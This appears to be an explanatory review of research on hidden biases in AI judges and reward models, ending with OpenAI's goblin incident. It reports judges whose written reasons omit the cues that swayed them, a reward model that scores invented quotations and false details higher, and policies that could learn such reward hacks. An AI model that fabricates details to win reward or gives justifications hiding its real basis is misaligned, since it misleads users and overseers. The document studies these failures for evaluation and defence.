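Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six language models to judge pairs of answers with made-up tags. One tag might read "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", while the other dated Response 2 to 1950. Each model judged every pair twice, with the tags swapped the second time and the answers unchanged. A judge that ignored the tags would pick the same answer both times.

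Other tags gave the answer's source (such as a human expert or a language model) or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. For each comparison, the researchers used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

In the table below, the first number is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge picked the first answer when that answer had the named tag. The number in brackets is the share of written justifications that mentioned the tag.

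| Judge | "Educated" author, ELI5 | "Educated" author, LitBench | Written in 2025, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (2.5%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 (3.5%) | 19 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 (58%) | 35 (6.5%) | 31 (0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 (76%) | 74 (13%) | 29 (5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32 (3%) | 65 (1.5%) | 71 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 36 (7%) | 46 (5.5%) | 14 (0%) |

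These are net shifts, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the number of changed verdicts may be higher. Averaged over the six judges, the education tag's effect on verdicts rose from about 31 points on explanations to 41 on creative writing, while the share of justifications mentioning the tag fell from 25% to 5%. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on such shortcuts when quality is a matter of taste. That would fit the earlier point about ties, though GPT-4o shifted less on creative writing than on explanations.

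All six judges also favoured answers attributed to an "old" author, by 7 to 31 points, and none of the justifications on LitBench mentioned age. Gender and ethnicity made little difference, with shifts ranging from 6 points one way to 8 the other and no consistent direction, though 100 pairs are too few to detect a small preference. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their justifications on ELI5, even though it had almost no net effect on their verdicts there.

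Some of these tags are arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and an author's education is weak evidence of accuracy for a judge that can't check the facts. It is much harder to see why an educated author would make a story better. Even when a tag is fair evidence, a justification that omits it misleads the reader about how the judge decided.

### Why a judge's reasons are a weak check

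The answer format explains part of the gap between the cues the judges followed and the cues they mentioned. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges for a choice first and then a brief reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason could not have influenced the choice.

Having the judge reason before it decides doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the instructions included an extra sentence saying what the scores would lead to, such as retraining the model that wrote the answers or releasing it to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest shift in 72 comparisons, which probably overstates the typical effect, was in a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1% of one set of borderline answers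 unsafe without the extra sentence and 23.3% with the sentence about release. A keyword search of the 4,560 pieces of reasoning this model wrote when given the extra sentences found no mention of the consequences.

Some newer judges mention the cue, but that doesn't make their explanations much more useful. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compares complete answers with versions that also display citations. When asked only which it preferred, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 371 times out of 400 and called the rest ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 147 times. When the prompt put correctness first, the totals fell to 2 and 0. On one set of questions, every justification for choosing the cited version contained words associated with citations, but so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's justifications for calling a tie. A search for those words would therefore flag nearly every verdict, including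 those that citations hadn't decided.

Whether an AI judge mentions a cue is poor evidence of whether the cue affected its verdict. Changing the cue and asking for the verdict again is a much better test.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges two paraphrased summaries by the same model, labelling one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarisation program. Misleading labels led the judges to heavily rewrite their explanations even when their choice didn't change. When the researchers then revealed the correct labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

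Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped. Making them quote evidence for each criterion first, then score the summaries using only those notes, cut the rate of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. The judges also called most pairs ties, which is sensible for two paraphrases but makes it unclear how well the method would work on answers that really differ.

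In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They tested whether cues such as fake references, emotional language and a claim that most people prefer one answer changed the judges' verdicts. Because verdicts can also change when the same prompt is sent again, they counted only the changes beyond that random variation. The current models hardly reacted to the order of the answers, a well-known weakness of earlier judges, but other cues could still mislead them.

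Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less to run but return only a probability for each option, with no written explanation. Each was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. They were more biased than the 2026 language models, although the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge. Most cues mainly flipped verdicts that the model had been unsure of, as expected from a small, constant bias.

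Judges that can look up the evidence can still be swayed by cues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that telling such judges in a note that the work had a fault swayed them far more than asking them to check for one. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to an expert in the field.

### The right information and the wrong verdict

When a judge's verdict and explanation are both unreliable, researchers can examine its internal computation. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They mainly tested 50 openly available judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better-looking answer is the worse one. They showed each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6%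 of the time, worse than a coin flip, although the median judge reached 89% on the benchmark's easy part.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's activations, without changing the judges. The probe scored 0.846 on pairs held out from training.

The probe might have reached that figure mostly by learning to prefer shorter answers, since always picking the shorter answer scores about 0.80 on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Accuracy fell to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so about half of the original advantage over chance remained. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the judges' own verdicts scored 0.482.

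So a judge can contain information that favours the better answer and still choose the worse one. But the probe had an advantage, because it learned from human labels what counts as better on this benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram also caution that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network used it to reach its verdict.

Some internal pathways do affect the judge's verdict. Switching off a few attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, reduced the preference for one position by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Deleting a single pattern from the activations removed the preference for longer answers. Agreement with human labels did not improve, however, so removing one irrelevant criterion does not by itself make a judge rely on a better one.

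The probe's advantage was greatest where surface features were most misleading. Across eight benchmarks, its gain over the raw verdict tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where length predicted almost nothing, the probe did slightly worse than verdicts averaged over both answer orders. It also gave no gain on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because with no second answer there is no difference in length or position to mislead the judge.

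The researchers trained a small model on one judge's verdicts on the LLMBar pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using preference labels without a separate reward model. The trained model agreed with human preferences on 46.3% of held-out pairs. The same model trained on the probe's labels reached 78.7%, close to the 82.5% it reached with human labels, though the test had only 80 pairs.

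### Choosing a judge means choosing criteria

Different judges also lean in different directions. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, using 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection of researchers' choices between two answers to a scientific question, both with citations. That is far more than the 30 pairs that left GPT-3.5-Turbo's lean on pets, colours and flavours in doubt. They had four models judge the same SciArena pairs, then estimated how each feature of an answer was related to the answer's chance of winning, with the other measured features held fixed.

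People slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, and the four AI judges preferred them more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in that range went with a chance of winning that was 1.8 points higher with people and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher with the AI judges. More citations lowered an answer's chances by 3.5 points with people, 2.1 with Llama and 12.8 with Skywork, a model trained specifically for judging, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen.

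The formulas from the first section give a rough idea of how this could affect a policy. If two answers were otherwise tied and one had more citations by that same standard deviation, Skywork would choose the one with more citations about 37% of the time and Llama about 48%. These rates correspond to reward-model penalties of roughly 0.52 and 0.08 points. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would cut the odds of the answer with more citations by a factor of nearly 190 under Skywork's labels and 2.3 under Llama's. This calculation treats a correlation as a fixed preference, which Hou and colleagues don't claim it is, but it illustrates how the choice of judge could decide whether a trained model cites heavily or sparingly.

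It is hard to say which judges are biased towards longer answers, because human preferences about length differed between datasets. On SciArena, Llama, Gemma and Qwen reliably preferred longer answers, but people and Skywork did not, so Skywork looks like the better judge on this point. On ResearchQA, a second dataset with 169 usable comparisons, people favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, more than any of the four models did, and Skywork's indifference to length put it furthest from the human labels. Adding an instruction about length to the prompt changed fewer than 3% of the judges' decisions.

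It is also unclear how much the accuracy of citations affects these judges' preferences, since the judges couldn't open the sources. Hou and colleagues tested this by damaging the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the wrong web address to each title, which is much harder to notice, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Random wrong years from the past lowered preference more than future years did, even though future years are plainly impossible.

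### Searching for a judge's biases automatically

So far, researchers had to think of a cue before they could test it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search. Their method starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and works in a loop:

1. A strong "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it appeals to one of the known biases.
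2. The judge compares the answers. Whenever it picks the worse one, it has to explain why and then expand on that explanation.
3. The teacher reads the explanations, proposes biases that could account for the errors, and merges those that overlap.
4. To test each proposal, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, a dataset of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge then makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the bias joins the list for the next round.

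In at most four rounds, the method found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models. The biases included preferences for novelty and for answers that match the source text word for word. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

The number of biases is less impressive than it looks, because any increase in errors was enough to confirm one. The list of 14 for Qwen3-8B includes "moral licensing" (roughly, accepting dubious advice that comes with ethical caveats), which raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three mistakes. The list also counts "educational value bias" and "educational bias" separately.

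Length may also explain much of the effect. The rewritten answers were longer, so Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison on another benchmark after cutting them to about the length of the originals. For the two judges tested, rewriting had raised error rates by about 21 points on average before the cut and raised them by 2.2 points after it. They conclude that length is not the main cause because some increase remained, although the cut removed about nine-tenths of it. Cutting an answer short can also remove its conclusion, so this test can't establish whether length is the main cause.

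The biases carried over to stronger judges. Lai and colleagues built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, using ten biases they had found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original pairs to 74.7% on the new ones, and that of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. The new test contains only pairs that had already misled another model whichever answer came first, so these figures describe a worst case rather than everyday judging.

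BIASSCOPE takes its proposals from the judge's explanations, so it could miss a cue they never mention, like the author's age in the LitBench experiment. Some preferences may be even harder to find, because a judge can pass them to another model through labels alone, even when the answers it compares have nothing to do with them, as Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*.

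## Triple spaces between words: an automated search for reward model biases

BIASSCOPE looks for biases in the explanations that judges give, but a reward model returns only a score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) presents a search that needs only these scores. One language model proposes features of an answer that might raise its score, another edits answers to test each feature, and the search develops new candidates from the most promising ones.

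### Two measures on edited pairs

Wang and colleagues use "attribute" for any feature of an answer that a short description can capture, such as ending with a question. To test an attribute A, they make counterfactual pairs, with and without A, and compute two averages over many prompts:

R(A) = average of (score of the version with A − score of the version without A)

J(A) = average verdict of an AI judge, counting 1 if it prefers the version with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise

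R here means the reward model's scores, whereas R(x, y) in the earlier definition of irrelevance was an answer's true quality. The judge is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper substitute for human readers. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, that is, if it raises the score even though the judge tends to prefer answers without it.

This definition of bias leaves out some irrelevant attributes. If a story is equally good with a cat or a dog, a fair judge will call the pair a tie, so J(A) will be 0.5 and a reward model's preference for cats won't count as a bias, however large it is. The definition also leaves out attributes that deserve a small bonus but get a huge one.

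### How the search works

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as drafting a workplace email or asking for the assistant's opinion on politicians, and used language models to turn each topic into a set of prompts. For each topic, the search works as follows.

1. Proposing. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests attributes that might explain the order. Its instructions don't mention reward models, because Wang and colleagues didn't want it to repeat biases it knew from its training data. They also reverse the scores it sees, which steers it towards features that people might dislike. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates.
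2. Rewriting. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, edits existing answers to add the attribute. Its instructions are to leave everything else alone, including mistakes. The original answer serves as the version without the attribute.
3. Scoring. The reward model scores both versions, which gives R(A). The search drops many of the candidates with the lowest values, and the judge compares the pairs for the rest, which gives J(A).
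4. Selecting. The search keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. Varying. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, taking its history into account. The variations and the survivors go back to step 2.

Over five rounds, the researchers test 320 candidates per topic and keep ten. They then measure these again on new prompts, this time with edits from three models: GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. If an effect appears with all three, it is less likely to be caused by a quirk of one editor.

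A candidate passes only if its results on both measures are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, and test the remaining candidates on a third set of prompts.

### Ten biases in a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They found 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

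The table below shows six of the 17. Each cell in the R(A) and J(A) columns gives the results for edits by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Attribute added | Topic | R(A) | J(A) | Significant for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
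| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

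"Hope this helps!" is the closest match to the preference for cats. Adding it raised the score by about 0.9 points whichever model made the edit, while the judge favored responses with and without it about equally. Wang and colleagues don't count it as a bias, but it is a good example of an irrelevant criterion. A search for similar criteria would look for attributes with a large R(A) and a J(A) close to 0.5.

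Two of the ten significant results are weaker than the rest. An effect had to hold for only two of the three editors, and the researchers applied this rule to the reward model and the judge separately. For the attribute about getting caught, the reward model's preference is clear with edits by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, and the judge's dislike is clear with edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok, so only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly show both. The same is true of an attribute that encourages conspiracy theorists to document evidence. For each of the other eight, edits by at least two editors show both effects.

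### From a typing error to triple spaces

Wang and colleagues found the triple-space result the most surprising. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the proposing model couldn't have noticed them. But one answer contained a typing error, which led it to suggest typing errors as an attribute. Later rounds changed the idea step by step:

| Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
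| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a search that kept only candidates with a high R(A) would have dropped them. They probably survived because the judge disliked them so much that few candidates could beat them on J(A). The values in this table come from small batches of prompts. In the final test, triple spaces added 1.00 to 1.27 points, and the judge almost never preferred them.

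The effect also depended heavily on the request. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the score rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and fell by 3.68 for workplace emails. It clearly rose on 11 topics and clearly fell on seven. The average over all 20 is only about 0.07 points, so averaging over an even mix of these prompts would have shown almost no effect.

The researchers observe that conversational requests for plain text usually showed the bias, but workplace emails and short scientific explanations, which are also plain text, had the largest penalties. Alternatively, odd spacing might make an answer harder for the reward model to assess and move the answer's score towards the middle, so the scores of poor answers would rise and those of good answers would fall. The paper doesn't test this, but comparing the change in score with each answer's original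 score would be a simple way to check.

### Rewarding invented details

The reward model also tended to score answers higher when they were edited to include an invented quotation. This finding came from questions about plausible events that never happened, such as whether an update to a video game had secretly let players on different systems play together. In the published examples, the original answers stated that the information couldn't be verified or provided, while the edited versions added a made-up quotation, such as one from the game's developer.

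Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a case of something broader. Before seeing the final test results, they wrote a new attribute by hand, which was to include specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. They told the editing models to keep the answer's length and style, and not to change whether it refused the request. The false details raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52 points, with a margin of error of 0.51, and the judge's win rate for them was 0.156. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap means the reward model assigns the false version a 93% chance of being the better answer.

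The researchers speculate that such a preference could help explain an earlier finding that RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. The experiment supports the first step of that explanation, that the reward model rewards convincing falsehoods, but the researchers did not train a policy. The experiment also shows that the attribute a search returns may describe the reward model's preference too narrowly, so Wang and colleagues recommend reading the edited pairs by hand.

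### Is a preference for lists a bias?

Before the main search, Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features, including bold text, lists and emojis. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks. On the broad mixture, the reward model favoured only bold text, and turning an answer into a list changed its score by 0.02 points. On the how-to requests, the list format added 2.30 points.

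A preference for lists in how-to guides looks like good judgement, because numbered steps make it easier for someone following a recipe or changing a tyre to find their place again after each step. The format is therefore relevant to these requests by the definition of irrelevance in the first section, even if it is irrelevant to most others. Wang and colleagues don't report the judge's verdicts for formatting, so it is unclear whether the preference is a bias by their own definition.

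The reward model could be right to prefer the list, but the size of the bonus is harder to defend. A 2.30-point gap gives the list a 91% chance of winning against the same content in prose. A list with a missing step would also beat a complete guide in paragraphs, unless the reward model deducted more than 2.30 points for the omission. One could test whether the bonus is too large by asking people whether they would rather follow a slightly worse guide in list form or a better one in prose.

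### What the search might miss

To see what the proposing step overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward three attributes that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used one model as both the reward model and the judge. They added a bonus for the attribute to its score as the reward model, subtracted the same amount from its score as the judge, and added random noise to both scores.

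The proposing model often named the right attribute even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. This suggests that the model was partly listing any difference between the answers, whether or not the scores varied with it, so the later tests would have to separate the reward model's real preferences from the other differences.

Success depended much more on how common the attribute was. The model did best when many of the answers had the attribute and many didn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread bias, but three planted attributes and ten trials per setting are limited evidence for that. The first step is more likely to miss rare attributes, which the search can then find only through variations, as it did with triple spaces.

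The researchers also tested whether repeated rounds improve the results. They compared the full five-round search with a three-round version and with a flat search that proposed all 320 candidates at once and kept the best. They call the flat version best-of-N, where N is the number of candidate biases rather than answers. They scored each search by adding up the R(A) values of the biases it found, counting a bias for less if it resembled a stronger one on the list. Five rounds did best, followed by three, and the flat search came last.

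Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases to compare, so they call for more runs. The advantage may also come partly from repeated testing rather than better ideas. Candidates that survive several rounds are tested on new prompts each time, while the flat search tested each of its 320 candidates on a single batch of 32 prompts and was more likely to keep candidates that scored well by chance.

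### Edits that change too much

R(A) measures the effect of an attribute only if the edit changes nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how this can fail. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it lost its opening vowel, which made the reward model appear to penalise opening vowels.

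To correct for this, they edited the review twice. They asked GPT-4o to restore the opening vowel in the corrected review, then compared the two edited versions, neither of which had typing errors. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. Across the whole dataset, the false effect from single edits grew with the number of typing errors, while the estimate from double edits stayed near zero. The method assumes that the editor makes the same accidental changes in both directions and that these changes affect the score equally whether or not the attribute is present.

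Wang and colleagues compare the original answer with a single edited version, so this kind of error could affect their results. They say they asked for minimal edits, discouraged attributes that would require major changes, and used three editors. In their checks, a language model rated at least 95% of each editor's changes 9 or 10 out of 10 for precision. They still acknowledge that they can't guarantee each edit changes only the intended attribute.

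Requiring the judge to prefer the unedited version also gives some protection against editors that tidy up the text while making the edit. Tidying would tend to inflate R(A), but it would also tend to raise J(A), making it harder for J(A) to fall below 0.5. This is hardly a concern for triple spaces, because the three editors gave similar results and a line of code could make the same edit without changing any words.

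The results based on bare refusals are more doubtful. In one published pair, the user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request." The edited version adds a sentence about mistakes that get people caught, which takes it from 5 words to 29. The reward model may give a higher score because of what that sentence says, or it may give a higher score to anything longer than a bare refusal. Adding a different sentence of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

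The choice of editor may also have affected which candidates the search found. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini until the last stages to save money, and its edits produced the largest R(A) for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected if the three editors were interchangeable. The search may have favoured attributes that gained from GPT-5 mini's accidental changes, although GPT-5 mini may also just add attributes more forcefully. Long bullet points gained 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini but less than 1 with either of the others, which shows why the extra editors were needed.

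### Biases that the judge shares

If the judge has the same bias as the reward model, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the attribute. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly aligned with human values. They also print sample pairs so readers can see that the edited answers are worse. The samples help readers check whether the judge wrongly marked down harmless attributes, but they can't reveal harmful attributes that the search discarded because the judge favored them.

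This risk is substantial for the Skywork model, because it learned largely from AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained on 26 million preference pairs. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, language models labelled answers with the help of similar examples labelled by people. The second stage supplied most of the data and involved no human annotation. Liu and colleagues combined labels from several models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias, and they report that the reward model resists stylistic biases. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 may share any bias that the labelling models have in common.

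One alternative is to check against an answer key, as Lai and colleagues did with JudgeBench. Agreement between models can't hide a bias there, because a wrong answer is wrong even if every model prefers it. The largest average increase in errors, 11.1 percentage points, was in mathematics, where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes. However, this method doesn't work for requests that have no correct answer, such as a funny story or an opinion on a politician.

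### An explainer trained on the reward model's reactions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels as the check instead. It also replaces the repeated search with a language model trained to explain one reward model's scores. This explainer receives two answers and the reward model's ranking of them, then names behaviours that might account for the difference.

The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then suggests several explanations for each new pair of answers, and another model tests each explanation by editing both answers. Adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a second round of training with direct preference optimisation.

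For one reward model, this second round raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests, so 48% is well above chance, but about half of the explanations are still wrong or unconfirmed.

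To look for biases, He and colleagues gave the explainer 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six potential biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- more formal or technical wording
- repeating details from the user's question
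- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

In their example of the last one, the edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, although nothing in the prompt supports that figure.

Human labels make this method less vulnerable to biases that AI models share, but people also tend to prefer longer answers, and a reward model that shares this preference will agree with their labels. When the reward model disagrees with a label, the label may be noisy. Even if the reward model chose the wrong answer, the behaviour the explainer named may have contributed little to the choice.

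Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for each bias, since they measured its average effect on unseen prompts and corrected for the number of candidates. He and colleagues report no comparable figures for their six biases. Their explainer takes less compute to reuse once trained, and they used the biases it found to retrain reward models. But it looks for differences between two existing answers, so it would be unlikely to detect a bias toward triple spaces unless one of the answers already had them.

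### Would a policy learn these habits?

Wang and colleagues point out that a language model trained with this reward model may never learn some of the biases, because it would first have to write answers that show them. Triple spaces raise the reward on political questions by 1.39 points on average. By the formula in the first section, a bonus of that size multiplies the odds of such an answer by about a million at β = 0.1. If the reference policy used triple spaces in one answer in a billion, the optimal policy would use them in about one in 900. Actual training would probably produce them even less often.

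Invented quotations are a more realistic danger. About 1.6% of the sampled answers about made-up events contained an uncited quotation from an official or agency, so a policy that behaved like the models that wrote them would produce plenty of examples for training to reinforce. With a bonus of about 1.2 points and the same β, the optimal policy would include such a quotation in nearly every answer unless another part of the reward penalized it.

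## Goblins in ChatGPT: a style reward that favoured creature words

ChatGPT's references to goblins reached users, whereas the biases that Wang and colleagues found might never do so. OpenAI later traced the references to a reward used in training. The main source for the incident is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

### A verbal tic and a personality setting

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases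 did not seem alarming at the time.

Gizmodo reports that after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This setting added a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the conversation) describing a playful, nerdy mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

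Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI argues that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if ChatGPT had picked them up from an internet trend.

The concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblins without any reward for them. The growth between models is harder to attribute to the prompt. The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell by 3.2% under the default personality. Android Authority reports a nearly 40-fold rise across ChatGPT, but that number matches the Nerdy figure. If usage of each personality was steady and the other personalities behaved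 like the default, the overall rise was less than threefold.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was amplifying the habit. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same tasks, and several reward signals may score them. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. It didn't publish a formula, but for each reward signal the comparison amounts to

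uplift = average score of answers with a creature word − average score of answers without one,

with both averages taken over answers to the same task. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the cause of the uplift. Answers to requests about fantasy games tend to mention goblins, and if those answers also happened to score well, a comparison across all tasks would show an uplift even if the word had no effect on the reward. Looking at several signals helps test whether the answers with goblins were simply better, since signals meant to measure other qualities should then have scored them higher too.

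However, the audit doesn't hold the rest of the answer fixed. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the word itself may have had no effect on the score. OpenAI reports no test on counterfactual pairs, such as two copies of an answer that differ only in using "goblin" or "glitch". Its statement that it gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" is therefore somewhat stronger than the audit supports.

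Mentions of goblins could have increased in either case, because reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring answer more likely as a whole, including words that contributed nothing to the score. But the difference matters for the fix. If the reward was for playfulness and mentioning goblins was just an easy way to sound playful, a model trained on the same reward without creature words could develop another mannerism.

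The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the uplift was in any of them. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with a positive result in 16. With those numbers, a reward unrelated to creature words would produce a result at least this high by chance about 1% of the time, though chance would be more plausible if the auditors picked the most suspicious of many signals. The separate finding that goblins clustered under Nerdy makes chance an unlikely explanation.

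OpenAI could compare the reward scores directly, but people outside a company can rarely check them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of another overused construction in AI prose ("good, indeed excellent"), describes earlier research on why models overuse "delve" and "intricate". The researchers compared models and found results consistent with RLHF playing a part, but they left the cause open.

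### Why creatures?

OpenAI doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creature words or how the reward signal worked. The signal could have been a reward model trained on preference labels, or an AI judge scoring answers against a description of the personality. The incident shows that a reward can favour an irrelevant criterion, but without these details it can't be traced to any particular set of labels.

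Shortly before OpenAI published its findings, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had given their feedback too much weight. The LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected this and several rival guesses. OpenAI's account supports the part of Alexander's guess about training, but it doesn't mention human raters.

Programmers' slang may explain why the model wrote about goblins before any reward reinforced them. One commenter under the post pointed out that creatures have long been part of that slang, and quoted an early Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" collects what the user types. That would make creature metaphors a natural choice for a model told to be nerdy, though nobody has tested this.

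A creature metaphor can also suit the Nerdy prompt, and a user who asked for playful language may have liked an occasional mention of goblins. The habit became a clear fault when it appeared in responses to users who hadn't asked for such language.

### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond it, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though the rates themselves could still be very different. For example, if both tripled, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 6% to 18% with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it.

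A real policy is a single network that answers every prompt, so training that changes its behaviour on one prompt can change its behaviour on others. The formula for the optimal policy in the first section leaves this out. It treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that a bonus applied only under the Nerdy prompt would not make creature words more common without that prompt.

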